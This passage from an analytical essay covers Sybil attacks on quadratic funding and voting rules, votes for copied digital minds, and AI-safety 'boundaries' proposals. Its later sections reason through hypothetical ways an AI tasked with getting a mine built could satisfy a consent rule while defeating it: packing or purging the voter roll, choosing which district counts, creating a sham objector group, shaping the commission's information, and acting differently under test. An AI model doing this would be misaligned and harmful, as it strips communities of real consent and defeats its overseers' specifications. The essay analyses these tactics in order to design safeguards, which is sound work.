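The formula corrects each donor's incentive to give too little. Ideally, a project grows until the last dollar spent on it brings its users a dollar of benefit in total. With ordinary donations, each donor stops much too soon, when her last dollar brings a dollar of benefit to her alone. Under quadratic funding, if the square root of a donor's contribution is 1 per cent of the sum of all the square roots, her next dollar adds about $100 to the project. She keeps giving until a dollar in the project is worth only a cent to her. When every donor does this, their benefits from the last dollar add up to one dollar.

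This proof assumes that the sponsor can tell people apart. If the sponsor can't, one donor can split $100 evenly among 100 identities and turn it into $10,000. The subsidy comes from pairs of donors, and each pair that gives $1 apiece attracts $2. A hundred identities form 4,950 pairs, which attract $9,900 even if they all belong to one person.

A sponsor with a limited budget can pay only part of the subsidy, which makes fraud less profitable but still leaves some profit. Suppose a project receives 10 per cent of the quadratic amount plus 90 per cent of the ordinary donations. Someone who controls the project and poses as 20 donors giving $1 each gets back $58 for her $20, and even two identities get back $2.20 for $2. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl calculate that 20 identities only double her money and that she needs more than ten to profit, because they count only the quadratic part.

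Real people who conspire are less of a threat than one person with many accounts, because conspirators can cheat one another. Under this version, if 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project and share the proceeds, each makes at least $9,000. But a member who secretly keeps her $1,000 makes about $800 more, so the conspiracy may collapse unless the members can monitor one another.

Buterin and colleagues accept that quadratic funding can't work unless the sponsor controls fraud. They recommend identity checks, audits of small groups that receive large sums, and fines much larger than the amount stolen, because many fraudsters will escape detection.

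### How Gitcoin responded

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform best known for supporting open-source software, put quadratic funding into practice. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) describes two of its defences. A management team decides which projects to list, which makes it harder to collect subsidies through a sham project. Gitcoin also asks donors, through a system called Gitcoin Passport, to link at least one social media account and pay some cryptocurrency tokens. Donors can raise their identity score by locking up Gitcoin's own tokens.

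A linked account shows only that someone controls it. *New Online Communities* (2023) argues that Passport resists fakes only to the extent that it requires donors to prove they belong to a group. The paper also proposes using machine learning to find suspicious patterns in how accounts vote. Proof of membership helps if the group knows its members, but as Douceur showed, an attacker who already has fake identities in the group can use them to vouch for more.

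Setting the right price for an account is also hard. Suppose a sponsor divides $100,000 between two projects in proportion to their quadratic totals, and each project has 100 genuine donors who give $1. Each project receives $50,000. If someone adds 100 fake donors to one project at $1 each, its total rises from 10,000 to 40,000 and its share from 50 to 80 per cent. The fraud costs $100 and takes $30,000 from the other project. Each account would have to cost about $300 to make the fraud unprofitable, and almost nobody would pay that to give $1. A refundable deposit would be fairer, but it would still exclude people without $300 to spare.

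Buterin later suggested reducing the subsidy for pairs of donors who often support the same projects. Like other tests for coordination, this would also penalize friends and colleagues who share interests, and a careful operator could get around it by giving small sums to other projects.

Even Gitcoin would struggle to measure how well its defences work. It can count the accounts it rejects, but some of those may belong to real people, and it can't count the fakes it accepted as genuine donors.

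Similar formulas in voting have the same weakness. Many blockchain organizations give members one vote per token, which favours the rich. If an organization instead counts the square root of each member's tokens, someone with 10,000 tokens has only 100 votes. But if she splits them among 10,000 accounts, she has 10,000 votes again. The title of *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a paper on Sybil attacks against such organizations, refers to this problem. A concave formula gives less voting power for each additional token, but splitting the tokens makes power proportional to wealth again, so the formula restrains only rich members who honestly use one account.

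### Rules that ignore duplicate votes

A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody gains by voting more than once. *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2008) identifies every rule that has this property, treats all the options alike and never makes people worse off for voting. These rules barely respond to votes. With two options, the most responsive one chooses an option if every voter supports it and otherwise tosses a coin. If 100 people vote for one option and one person votes for the other, each option still has a 50 per cent chance of winning.

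Suppose one villager has voted for a mine and a second vote for the mine arrives. If the same villager cast it, it must not help the mine, or she would gain by cheating. If a neighbour who agrees with her cast it, it must not hurt the mine, or he would have done better not to vote. The two cases are indistinguishable under the rule, so the second vote and any later ones must have no effect. The result can then depend only on whether each option has at least one supporter. If both do, a rule that treats the options equally must decide by coin toss.

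With three options, the most responsive rule draws two at random, chooses the one that every voter prefers, and tosses a coin if the voters disagree. Even an option that everyone ranks first loses a third of the time, because it isn't drawn.

Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, studied a weaker requirement, that nobody should gain by repeating the same vote. They found that no rule without an element of chance can meet this requirement, treat all options alike and never penalize voting.

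A rule can avoid the coin toss by favouring one option. If a mine needs everyone's consent, extra votes in favour make no difference, and neither does a second objection from someone who has already objected. But this protects the village only from eligible voters who vote twice, because a single invented villager can still block a mine that all the real ones want.

### When extra votes have a price

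Conitzer's result assumes that extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) instead assumed that each voter's first vote is free and each extra vote has a cost, *c*, expressed as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter.

When two options each have at least one vote, their best rule sets the leading option's probability of winning at ½ + *c* × its lead, up to a maximum of 1, where *c* is the cost of an extra vote as a share of what winning is worth. If *c* is 0.15, an option that leads by 3 votes to 2 wins 65 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 5 to 2 wins 95 per cent of the time. An extra vote adds at most 15 percentage points to an option's chances, which is worth no more than the vote costs, so nobody profits by buying one.

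The leading option is certain to win once its lead reaches 1/(2*c*). Most leads in a large electorate exceed this, so the chance of choosing the option most voters prefer approaches 100 per cent as the electorate grows. A small charge can therefore make a false-name-proof rule much more useful.

But the charge must be large enough compared with what the cheater stands to win. Suppose a mine is worth $10 million to a company and a fake vote costs $100. Then *c* is 0.00001, and a rule that removes the company's incentive to cheat would make the result certain only at a lead of 50,000 votes. In a village of 100 adults, even a vote of 99 to 1 would give the majority's choice only slightly more than a 50% chance of winning.

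The rule also fails if supporters share the cost of extra votes. Suppose the vote is tied at 2 to 2 and *c* is again 0.15. If both supporters of one option buy a vote, its chance rises from 50 to 80 per cent, so each gains 30 percentage points for a vote that costs the equivalent of 15. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that also removes this incentive, but it responds much less to votes. If an extra vote costs a tenth of what winning is worth and each option has between a third and two-thirds of the support, the rule chooses the less popular option at least 40 per cent of the time in a very large electorate. Organized interests do share costs, as the members of Broadband for America did in the FCC campaign, so this result may be the more realistic one.

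A system can also require new accounts to spend time earning influence instead of charging money for them. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a way for AI agents to vote on what belongs in a shared collection of knowledge. New agents start with the minimum voting weight and gain influence as they build a good record. In simulations with 100 agents under moderately difficult conditions, about 83 per cent of the items the system accepted deserved acceptance, compared with 79 per cent for simple majority voting. Under harsher conditions, the figures were 81 and 74 per cent.

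Johnson leaves a full analysis of deliberate attacks to later work, so these figures don't show how well the system would resist an operator who controls many agents. Such an operator could be patient, as Jia Tan was with xz Utils. Agents improve their reputation partly by voting for whatever the group decides, so fake agents could gain influence by voting with the majority for a while. An honest agent that was right when the majority was wrong would lose influence.

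### Requiring extra support for change

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon's *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2019) avoids coin tosses by favouring the status quo. The aim is to stop fake voters from forcing through a change that most genuine voters oppose, while still letting genuine voters make changes.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 votes may be fake. In the worst case for a proposal's opponents, all 200 fakes support it. Of the 800 genuine voters, more than 400 must also support it to form a majority. The proposal should therefore pass only if it receives more than 600 votes, or 60 per cent. In general, if a share *s* of the votes may be fake, change requires more than

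s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

of all votes. Any lower threshold would let the fakes win with the support of fewer than half the genuine voters.

The fakes may instead oppose the change. The proposal still needs more than 600 votes, but now all of them must come from the 800 genuine voters, so more than 75 per cent of those voters must support it. In general, the share of genuine voters in support must exceed (1 + s)/2 divided by (1 − s).

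| Share of votes that are fake | Share of all votes needed for change | Genuine support needed if every fake opposes change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61% |
| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 65% | more than 93% |
| one third | more than 67% | impossible |

Fake votes can block any change once they make up a third of the total, even if every genuine voter wants it. Idena's operators controlled more than a third of its accounts. If each account had carried one vote, this rule would have stopped them from imposing a change on the other participants but let them veto any change.

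Raising the threshold from a simple majority to 60 per cent makes it easier to block a proposal with fake votes and harder to pass one. Suppose 70 of 100 villagers support a proposal and 30 oppose it. An opponent would need 40 fake votes to block it under simple majority rule, but only 17 under the 60 per cent rule. If only 30 villagers support the proposal, it needs 41 fake votes to pass under simple majority rule and 76 under the 60 per cent rule.

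Whether this is a good trade depends on the status quo. A forest is hard to restore after mining, so a village may prefer the risk of blocking a good mine to the risk of approving a bad one. But the status quo can also do harm. The South Coast air district expected its rules on gas heaters to save lives, and a voting rule that favoured the status quo would have made it easier for fake objectors to defeat them.

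### Estimating the fakes and counting the absent

To set the threshold, the organizer must estimate how many voters are fake. If the organizer assumes 20 per cent but the true share is 30 per cent, the fakes can push through a change that only 43 per cent of genuine voters support. An estimate that is too high makes changes harder to pass than necessary.

Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for example by looking at their Facebook profiles. But AI can now produce a convincing profile, and a real person's profile may be attached to an account that someone else runs. A sample can also be too small to help. The South Coast district's check drew so few replies that an organizer could not have used it to decide whether to set the threshold just above 50 per cent or give up on voting.

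Low turnout among genuine voters makes the problem worse, because whoever controls the fakes can make all of them vote. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, give the example of a vote on public spending in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5 per cent of about 64,000 eligible people, or about 4,800, took part. In a vote like that, 2,400 fakes would cast a third of the ballots and could block any change under the rule, although they would number less than 4 per cent of the eligible population.

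Meir and colleagues propose adding imaginary votes for the status quo. In a yes-or-no vote, this has the same effect as raising the threshold. They prove that no rule can better balance preventing and permitting change if any genuine voters might stay away. The balance improves if the people who vote are a random sample and each absent person's vote goes to the voter whose views are closest. But voters often care more about the issue than non-voters do, so they are seldom a random sample.

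### When the duplicates have a right to vote

All these rules treat duplicates as fakes with no claim to a vote. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a future in which people can mass-produce digital minds that have strong moral claims to resources and influence. Such minds could outnumber humans because people could create them much faster, according to *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Nobody knows whether conscious digital minds are possible, but if they are, better identity checks can't solve the problem they raise for democracy.

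Suppose a town has 10,000 human voters and one digital mind that can copy itself. If the number of copies doubles every day, they will outnumber the humans after two weeks. Each copy is a separate mind that must live under the town's laws, so its vote is no more fake than the votes of the people bused into Wasco County. But if every copy gets a vote, whoever can afford the most computers can take over the town.

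*Ideas wanted*, a discussion post from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Shulman and Bostrom worked, asked what should happen to "one person, one vote" in such a world. Several answers are possible, but each seems to wrong someone.

The town could limit copying, but that would restrict a freedom humans have, which is to reproduce without permission. A reader who replied to *Ideas wanted* objected that giving every copy a vote would lead to severe limits on legal copying, even though copies would probably be very useful to anyone rich enough to run them. If creating happy lives is good, as some philosophers believe, the limit would also prevent a great deal of good.

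Making new copies wait before they can vote, as children do, would only postpone the takeover. If the town made copies wait 18 years, an organizer could create them 18 years before the election that mattered. Copies would also have to obey laws they had no say in, for a reason that does not apply to them. Children wait partly because they need time to learn and mature, whereas a copy of an adult mind starts with everything the adult knows.

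The copies could instead share the original's single vote, so that nobody gained votes by copying. This seems fair on the day of copying, when they all have the same memories and aims, but less fair ten years later, when one copy may depend on a mine for work and another may want to protect a stream. With 1,000 copies, each would have a thousandth of a vote, while a human neighbour had a whole one. A company that copied someone without her permission would also dilute her vote. And an organizer could get around the rule by generating new minds that were not copies of anyone. To prevent this, the town would have to restrict the votes of all new digital minds, including those not created for political reasons.

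The town could also reserve a fixed share of power for humans, no matter how many digital minds there were. This would protect humans from a takeover, but they might become a small minority that governs everyone else indefinitely.

Copies tend to make the same mistakes, as AI agents that share a model do, which is an argument for giving their votes less weight. But each copy would suffer separately if their town made a bad decision, and human twins who always agree still get two votes.

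Limits on copying seem the least unfair of these remedies. They restrict what existing minds can do, but they leave everyone who already exists with an equal vote. But they work only if people obey them. If someone illegally made 10,000 copies, giving the copies votes would reward the offender, and refusing would punish 10,000 minds that had broken no law. The town could fine or imprison the offender, but it would still have to decide whether the copies could vote.

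## How an AI could change which groups a protection rule recognizes

An AI that managed housing, jobs or public records could change an electorate in the course of ordinary work, whereas Rajneesh's followers had to charter buses to do so. One proposal in AI safety research is that an AI should respect boundaries, such as a person's skin or a country's border. The AI's power to change electorates is a problem for this proposal because it protects a group only if the AI recognizes the group and can't easily change who belongs to it.

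### Boundaries in AI safety

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, developed the idea of boundaries in a series of posts in 2022. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes him treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences. If he is right, an AI could learn what to leave alone before anyone had worked out everything people value.

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) divides the world into four parts, which for a villager are her thoughts (V), her actions (A), her perceptions (P) and everything else (E). Her actions and perceptions form her boundary. This boundary is a version of a Markov blanket, the set of variables through which a system and its surroundings affect each other.

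Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks. At each moment t, infiltration is

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Suppose an observer already knows the villager's current thoughts, actions and perceptions. Infiltration is how much more the observer could learn about her next thoughts and actions by also knowing the state of the rest of the world. A tasteless drug in her tea would increase infiltration, because it changes her thinking without passing through her senses. A matching measure, exfiltration, covers information that leaves her by routes other than her actions, such as a scanner that reads her thoughts.

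Critch does not treat every boundary crossing as a violation. Two paramecia, which are single-celled organisms, may open up to exchange DNA. If each opens through its own decision-making, neither has violated the other's boundary.

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, adopted boundaries for his plan to make powerful AI safe. In the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), he says he wants to formalize rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy or excluding them from cooperation. He gives the example of a patient who lets a surgeon cut out a tumour, which an overzealous protector would prevent unless the rule allowed for consent. Dalrymple thought Critch's broader idea of "boundary protocols" might solve this, but he did not yet see how to express it mathematically.

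Dalrymple also founded a research programme at ARIA, a UK government funding agency, and is now a technical adviser to it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes deploying an AI only after another system has checked a proof that the AI meets a safety specification. His sample specification requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI harms someone in a protected set who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The people who write the specification decide who is in the set, and human auditors review their work.

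Neither researcher says much about which groups deserve protection. Critch's examples of boundaries include national borders and the separation between social groups that have long kept apart. He also notes that a 2022 book by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Karl Friston describes communities as having boundaries. In the dialogue, Dalrymple agreed, as a first approximation, that he mainly meant the boundaries of humans, and "maybe" those of nations and institutions. A reader replied that a community's sovereignty depends on local law and custom, so people may have to choose among several possible boundaries.

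Since then the programme has concentrated on verification tools and cybersecurity. In her revised thesis, also called *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its current director Nora Ammann asks how the choices in a specification can be legitimate to the people they affect. That question comes before any proof, because a proof shows only that the AI meets the specification.

### Five ways to change a village's answer

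The village case below and the conclusions drawn from it are not Critch's or Dalrymple's. The village again has 100 adults, of whom 40 support a mine and 60 oppose it. This time the company asks an AI to get the mine built and tells it never to mine without majority consent. Another rule blocks the mine if at least 10 per cent of members file formal objections, and 20 of the opponents have done so.

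| What the AI changes | Count before | Count after |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 21 supporters | 40 of 100 in favour (40%) | 61 of 121 in favour (50.4%) |
| Removes 21 opponents from the roll | 40 of 100 in favour (40%) | 40 of 79 in favour (50.6%) |
| Has officials recognize only one district | 40 of 100 in favour (40%) | 35 of 50 in favour (70%) |
| Adds 101 members who never respond | 20 of 100 object (20%) | 20 of 201 object (just under 10%) |

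An AI could change who counts as a villager without changing any villager's mind about the mine. It could add members by offering jobs and housing to people who already support the mine. It could remove opponents by applying a definition of residence that excludes people who farm in the village but sleep elsewhere, as the census definition might in Katibhata and Pelanakona.

The district is the hardest case to judge. If 35 of its 50 adults support the mine, only five of the other 50 villagers do. An AI that can choose which half counts can therefore report either 70 or 10 per cent support. Either half might be the right one if only its residents depend on the stream that the mine would use. Werner Ulrich, who studies how planners define problems, calls such choices partial in two senses, because they cover only part of a situation and serve some parties better than others (Ulrich, 2022, *Assessing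 assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics*).

An AI can also fake a community's refusal. Suppose all 100 villagers want a clinic, but the rules let any recognized community group veto construction. A rival clinic's AI registers a group called the "River Guardians" with an invented membership list, then uses the group's veto to stop construction.

A rule can resist some of these tricks and still be open to others. Dalrymple once suggested a "night watchman" AI that would provide basic security for its citizens, who might include AIs. *boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023) quotes him as saying that the AI would judge an outcome by the citizen whose boundaries were violated most or who fell furthest short of basic resources. Suppose the mine scores −5 for one villager and 0 for the other 99. Adding 101 unharmed citizens would halve the average harm but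 leave the worst score at −5, so packing the village would not change the AI's judgment.

But removing that one villager from the list of citizens raises the score to 0. If a project harms nobody, one invented citizen with a score of −5 can block it. Judging by the worst-off citizen prevents dilution, but it makes each decision about who is a citizen more important.

### Breaking the rule and satisfying its wording

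If the AI starts digging after the village votes 60 to 40 against the mine, it breaks the rule. It also breaks the rule if it adds 21 invented residents to the roll, provided the rule requires real ones. But if it recruits 21 real supporters who settle in the village, it satisfies the rule's wording while defeating its purpose, which was to let the existing community refuse.

Dalrymple's sample specification could miss this. Suppose it counts losing land without consent as harm and treats the village as a member of the protected set. After the 21 arrive and vote, the village has formally consented. The AI could then produce a valid proof that it has harmed nobody.

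A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* gives a more extreme example. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining it. People die, though on a narrow reading the AI never crossed anyone's boundary. The compiler replies that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking that promise would be a violation. In the village example, the equivalent would be a promise not to change the electorate, which someone would have to think of in advance.

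The AI doesn't have to intend any of this. Suppose it generates 1,000 plans for the mine and discards those that the village would reject. If villagers dislike every version of the mine, the only plans left will be those that change who votes. If there were ten such plans, the AI would choose one of them, even if it had generated them for other reasons, such as housing the mine's workers.

An AI's reasons may be easier to test than a person's, because developers can run the AI repeatedly. They could tell it in some runs that the village has no vote and keep everything else the same. If it builds the housing in 90 of 100 runs when there is a vote and in five of 100 when there isn't, it builds the housing mainly to win. This test would fail if the AI recognized the test and behaved differently.

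The problem remains even if the AI has a good reason for building the housing. If it opens a hospital because people are ill, and 21 of the new nurses support the mine, the vote changes just as much. Evidence of the AI's motive helps developers decide whether to retrain it, but it doesn't show whether the nurses should vote, for the same reason that the commune's motive was a poor test of its recruits.

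### Why a causal test does not identify the community

If Markov blankets could show which groups really exist, an AI would have less room to choose which ones to recognize. Critch argues that boundaries have a relatively objective meaning because information theory can define them without referring to anyone's preferences. Such a definition may work for cells and people, but it works less well for deciding whether the village or the district should vote.

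Suppose every villager has a perfect boundary in Critch's sense. Then the combined perceptions and actions of any 50 villagers separate their minds from the rest of the world, whether those 50 are the district or people chosen at random. Both groups have a boundary, so the test gives no reason to prefer one.

A causal test may also find boundaries at several levels. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, a philosophical paper that uses Markov blankets, concludes that the mind's boundary is nested and sometimes includes things outside the person. If the same is true of groups, a household, a district and a village could all have genuine boundaries at once, and the law would still have to specify which one controls the land.

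Critch's definition also requires a living system to make decisions that keep it going as a system. This condition does distinguish between groups, but it favours organized ones, and organization is easy to manufacture. A company could give its 21 recruits an office, a chairperson, a common policy and a rule for replacing anyone who leaves. They would then look more like a single agent than the 60 opponents, who may never have met as a group and may oppose the mine for different reasons.

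The measure of infiltration can also miss outside control. Suppose an operator holds the key to a villager's account and votes in her place. If the operator tosses a coin to decide, nobody can predict the vote from the villager's thoughts and perceptions, and infiltration is one bit. If the operator always votes for the mine, the vote is perfectly predictable without knowing anything about the operator, so infiltration is zero and the account looks fully independent even though the operator still controls it.

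An investigator could instead ask whether the vote would change if the operator wanted something else. This is a better test, but the investigator has to know that there is an operator. It also doesn't distinguish an order from advice the voter could have ignored, since either may change her vote.

A community can have rights without a causal boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Wyoming as an example of a place whose border matches no physical break. People on either side of the border may watch the same television and work for the same firms, but only those inside it elect Wyoming's governor. An AI that protected only groups with a clear causal boundary would ignore many groups that the law protects.

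None of this refutes Critch, who proposed the definition to clarify problems such as how to contain an AI or keep it open to correction. But someone still has to decide which groups count, and that decision needs to be protected from the AI's influence.

### Fixing membership before the proposal

The village could close its membership roll before the company proposes the mine. The 21 recruits would then have no vote, so support would stay at 40 per cent. The 101 silent members would not dilute the objections, and the AI couldn't remove opponents from the roll. The rule must also specify which unit decides, because closing the village roll wouldn't stop officials from recognizing only the district.

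The weakness is timing, because an AI that expects to propose a mine next year can house supporters in the village this year. Closing the roll two years before any proposal would make that harder, but it would also act as a two-year residency requirement, so a woman who married into the village last year would have no say over the stream she drinks from.

A closed roll also becomes less accurate over time. If 5 per cent of the people on it leave each year, about 40 per cent will have gone after ten years. The village could close a new roll for each proposal, but then the AI could withdraw a failed proposal and try again after its recruits had qualified.

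A rule that recognizes only groups founded before the proposal would hurt new groups the most. People often organize only when a project threatens them, so the rule would exclude the River Guardians but also a genuine association of farmers who first met to discuss the mine. The village could let new groups speak and present evidence without giving them a veto. That would protect the clinic, but the farmers would depend on the village majority to act on what they said.

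### Counting independent controllers

If one operator controls all 21 new accounts, officials could count them as one vote, which would put support at 41 of 101, or about 41 per cent. If one operator runs the 101 silent accounts, counting them as one would put the objectors at 20 of 101, still well above the 10 per cent they need. This works well against an AI that runs many agents, provided officials can trace the agents to it.

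But it does nothing if the AI recruits 21 people who make up their own minds or persuades officials to recognize only the district. It stops a sham group only if a veto requires a minimum number of independent members, because otherwise the River Guardians need just one independent member to have a veto.

Officials may also assume that people who rely on others for help are controlled by them. A disabled woman may tell her carer how to fill in the form, and a grandfather may ask his family to send his vote from a shared phone. If the 100 adults live in 40 households and officials assume that each household has one controller, 60 people would lose their votes, probably including many women and adult children. New groups are also likely to look suspicious, because one founder often writes the letters and pays the bills.

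AI assistants make the count harder. Suppose 80 of the 100 villagers ask the same assistant how to vote and follow its advice. Counting them as one controller would leave 21 votes, with 20 belonging to the villagers who didn't ask. Counting them separately would give the assistant's provider great influence over 80 votes, which is especially dangerous if the provider also wants the mine.

A better approach is to count the 80 people separately but restrict the assistant. The village could bar the mining company from supplying it, publish the advice it gives and check whether it gives the same advice to people with different interests. People would still be free to take its advice, but these measures wouldn't make their votes independent evidence about the mine.

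### Discounting members the beneficiary created or paid

A rule could instead ignore members whom a project's beneficiary had created, recruited or paid, so the 21 supporters and the 101 silent members would not count. A group would also lose its veto if someone who gained from that veto funded the group. This would stop the River Guardians if officials could trace the money.

Partial discounts work less well. If each recruit's vote has weight w, the AI needs more than 20/w recruits to win, which means 21 at full weight and 41 at half weight. An AI that can build housing cheaply may build more to house the extra recruits. Only a weight of zero makes recruiting useless, but it is also the harshest rule for the recruits.

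Payment is a crude sign of who controls a vote. Suppose 15 of the village's 40 original supporters already work for the mining company. Excluding their votes would reduce support to 25 of 85, or about 29 per cent. Yet these workers may have lived in the village all their lives, and they would suffer if the mine polluted the stream. A poor community may depend on the company's money, just as a tribe may depend on money from a casino backer. If an AI supplied everyone in the village with electricity, medical care and an income, a rule that excluded anyone receiving such support would leave no votes to count.

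Using Dalrymple's comparison with doing nothing, the village could define membership more precisely by counting everyone who would have been a member if the AI had not acted. That would exclude the 21 recruits but keep the 15 longtime workers and people who had moved for unrelated reasons. It would also restore the votes of any opponents the AI had driven away, which a simple ban on paid members would not do.

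However, nobody can observe what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Officials would have to estimate it with a model, and an AI that helped build the model could influence the roll through it. Even without such influence, the model might predict that 30 people would have moved to the village but not which 30.

The comparison also becomes absurd over long periods. If the AI's roads and clinics affect where people live and whom they meet, then in a few decades many adults will exist only because of what the AI built, and they can't all be illegitimate voters. The rule could apply only for a few years after each major change, but then the AI could wait until that period ended. With digital minds, the difficulty would arise immediately.

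### Leaving recognition to a body the AI cannot influence

A court or elected commission could decide which group has a say and consider facts that a fixed formula would miss. This is the only one of these safeguards that directly addresses the district. The court or commission could find that both halves of the village drink from the stream and so reject the 70 per cent figure. It could also admit the woman who married into the village while refusing recruits who planned to leave after the vote.

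In a passage quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Critch writes that an AI must not interfere too much with a human's thinking about whether to correct it, for example by distorting what the human perceives. The commission would need the same protection when deciding who belongs to the village.

The commission can't be completely isolated from the AI, because it has to learn about a world that the AI is changing. If the AI moves 21 people into the village, their homes and jobs are real, and the commission must consider them. The AI might also write the population reports, help applicants prepare their cases or submit 10,000 applications at once. A realistic rule would bar the AI from selecting the commissioners, setting their budget or controlling their only source of information. Commissioners could also visit the village and interview a random sample of residents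 themselves.

Someone must decide who appoints the commission. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (davidad, 2022) proposed that stakeholders approve an AI's plans by a weighted majority vote, or by another method that such a majority preferred. Its author now considers the proposal largely outdated. If an AI could add stakeholders to that vote, it could pack the body meant to restrain it. The first list of stakeholders therefore has to come from outside the system, such as from an existing electorate, and it will inherit any unfairness in that source.

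A commission can also make the same two errors as officials who recognize tribes. Newcomers and dependants may lack the documents it expects. A new group may wait years for a decision, and the company could finish the mine in the meantime. An AI whose goal was to get the mine built would benefit from such delays even if it never influenced the commissioners.

The commission could reduce this harm by pausing irreversible work while it considers a plausible new group. But if each claim triggered a 90-day pause, four sham groups applying in turn could delay the clinic for almost a year. Allowing one pause per project, during which every group must apply, would limit the delay to 90 days. But a genuine group that formed after the pause would have to persuade the village or a court to act on its behalf.
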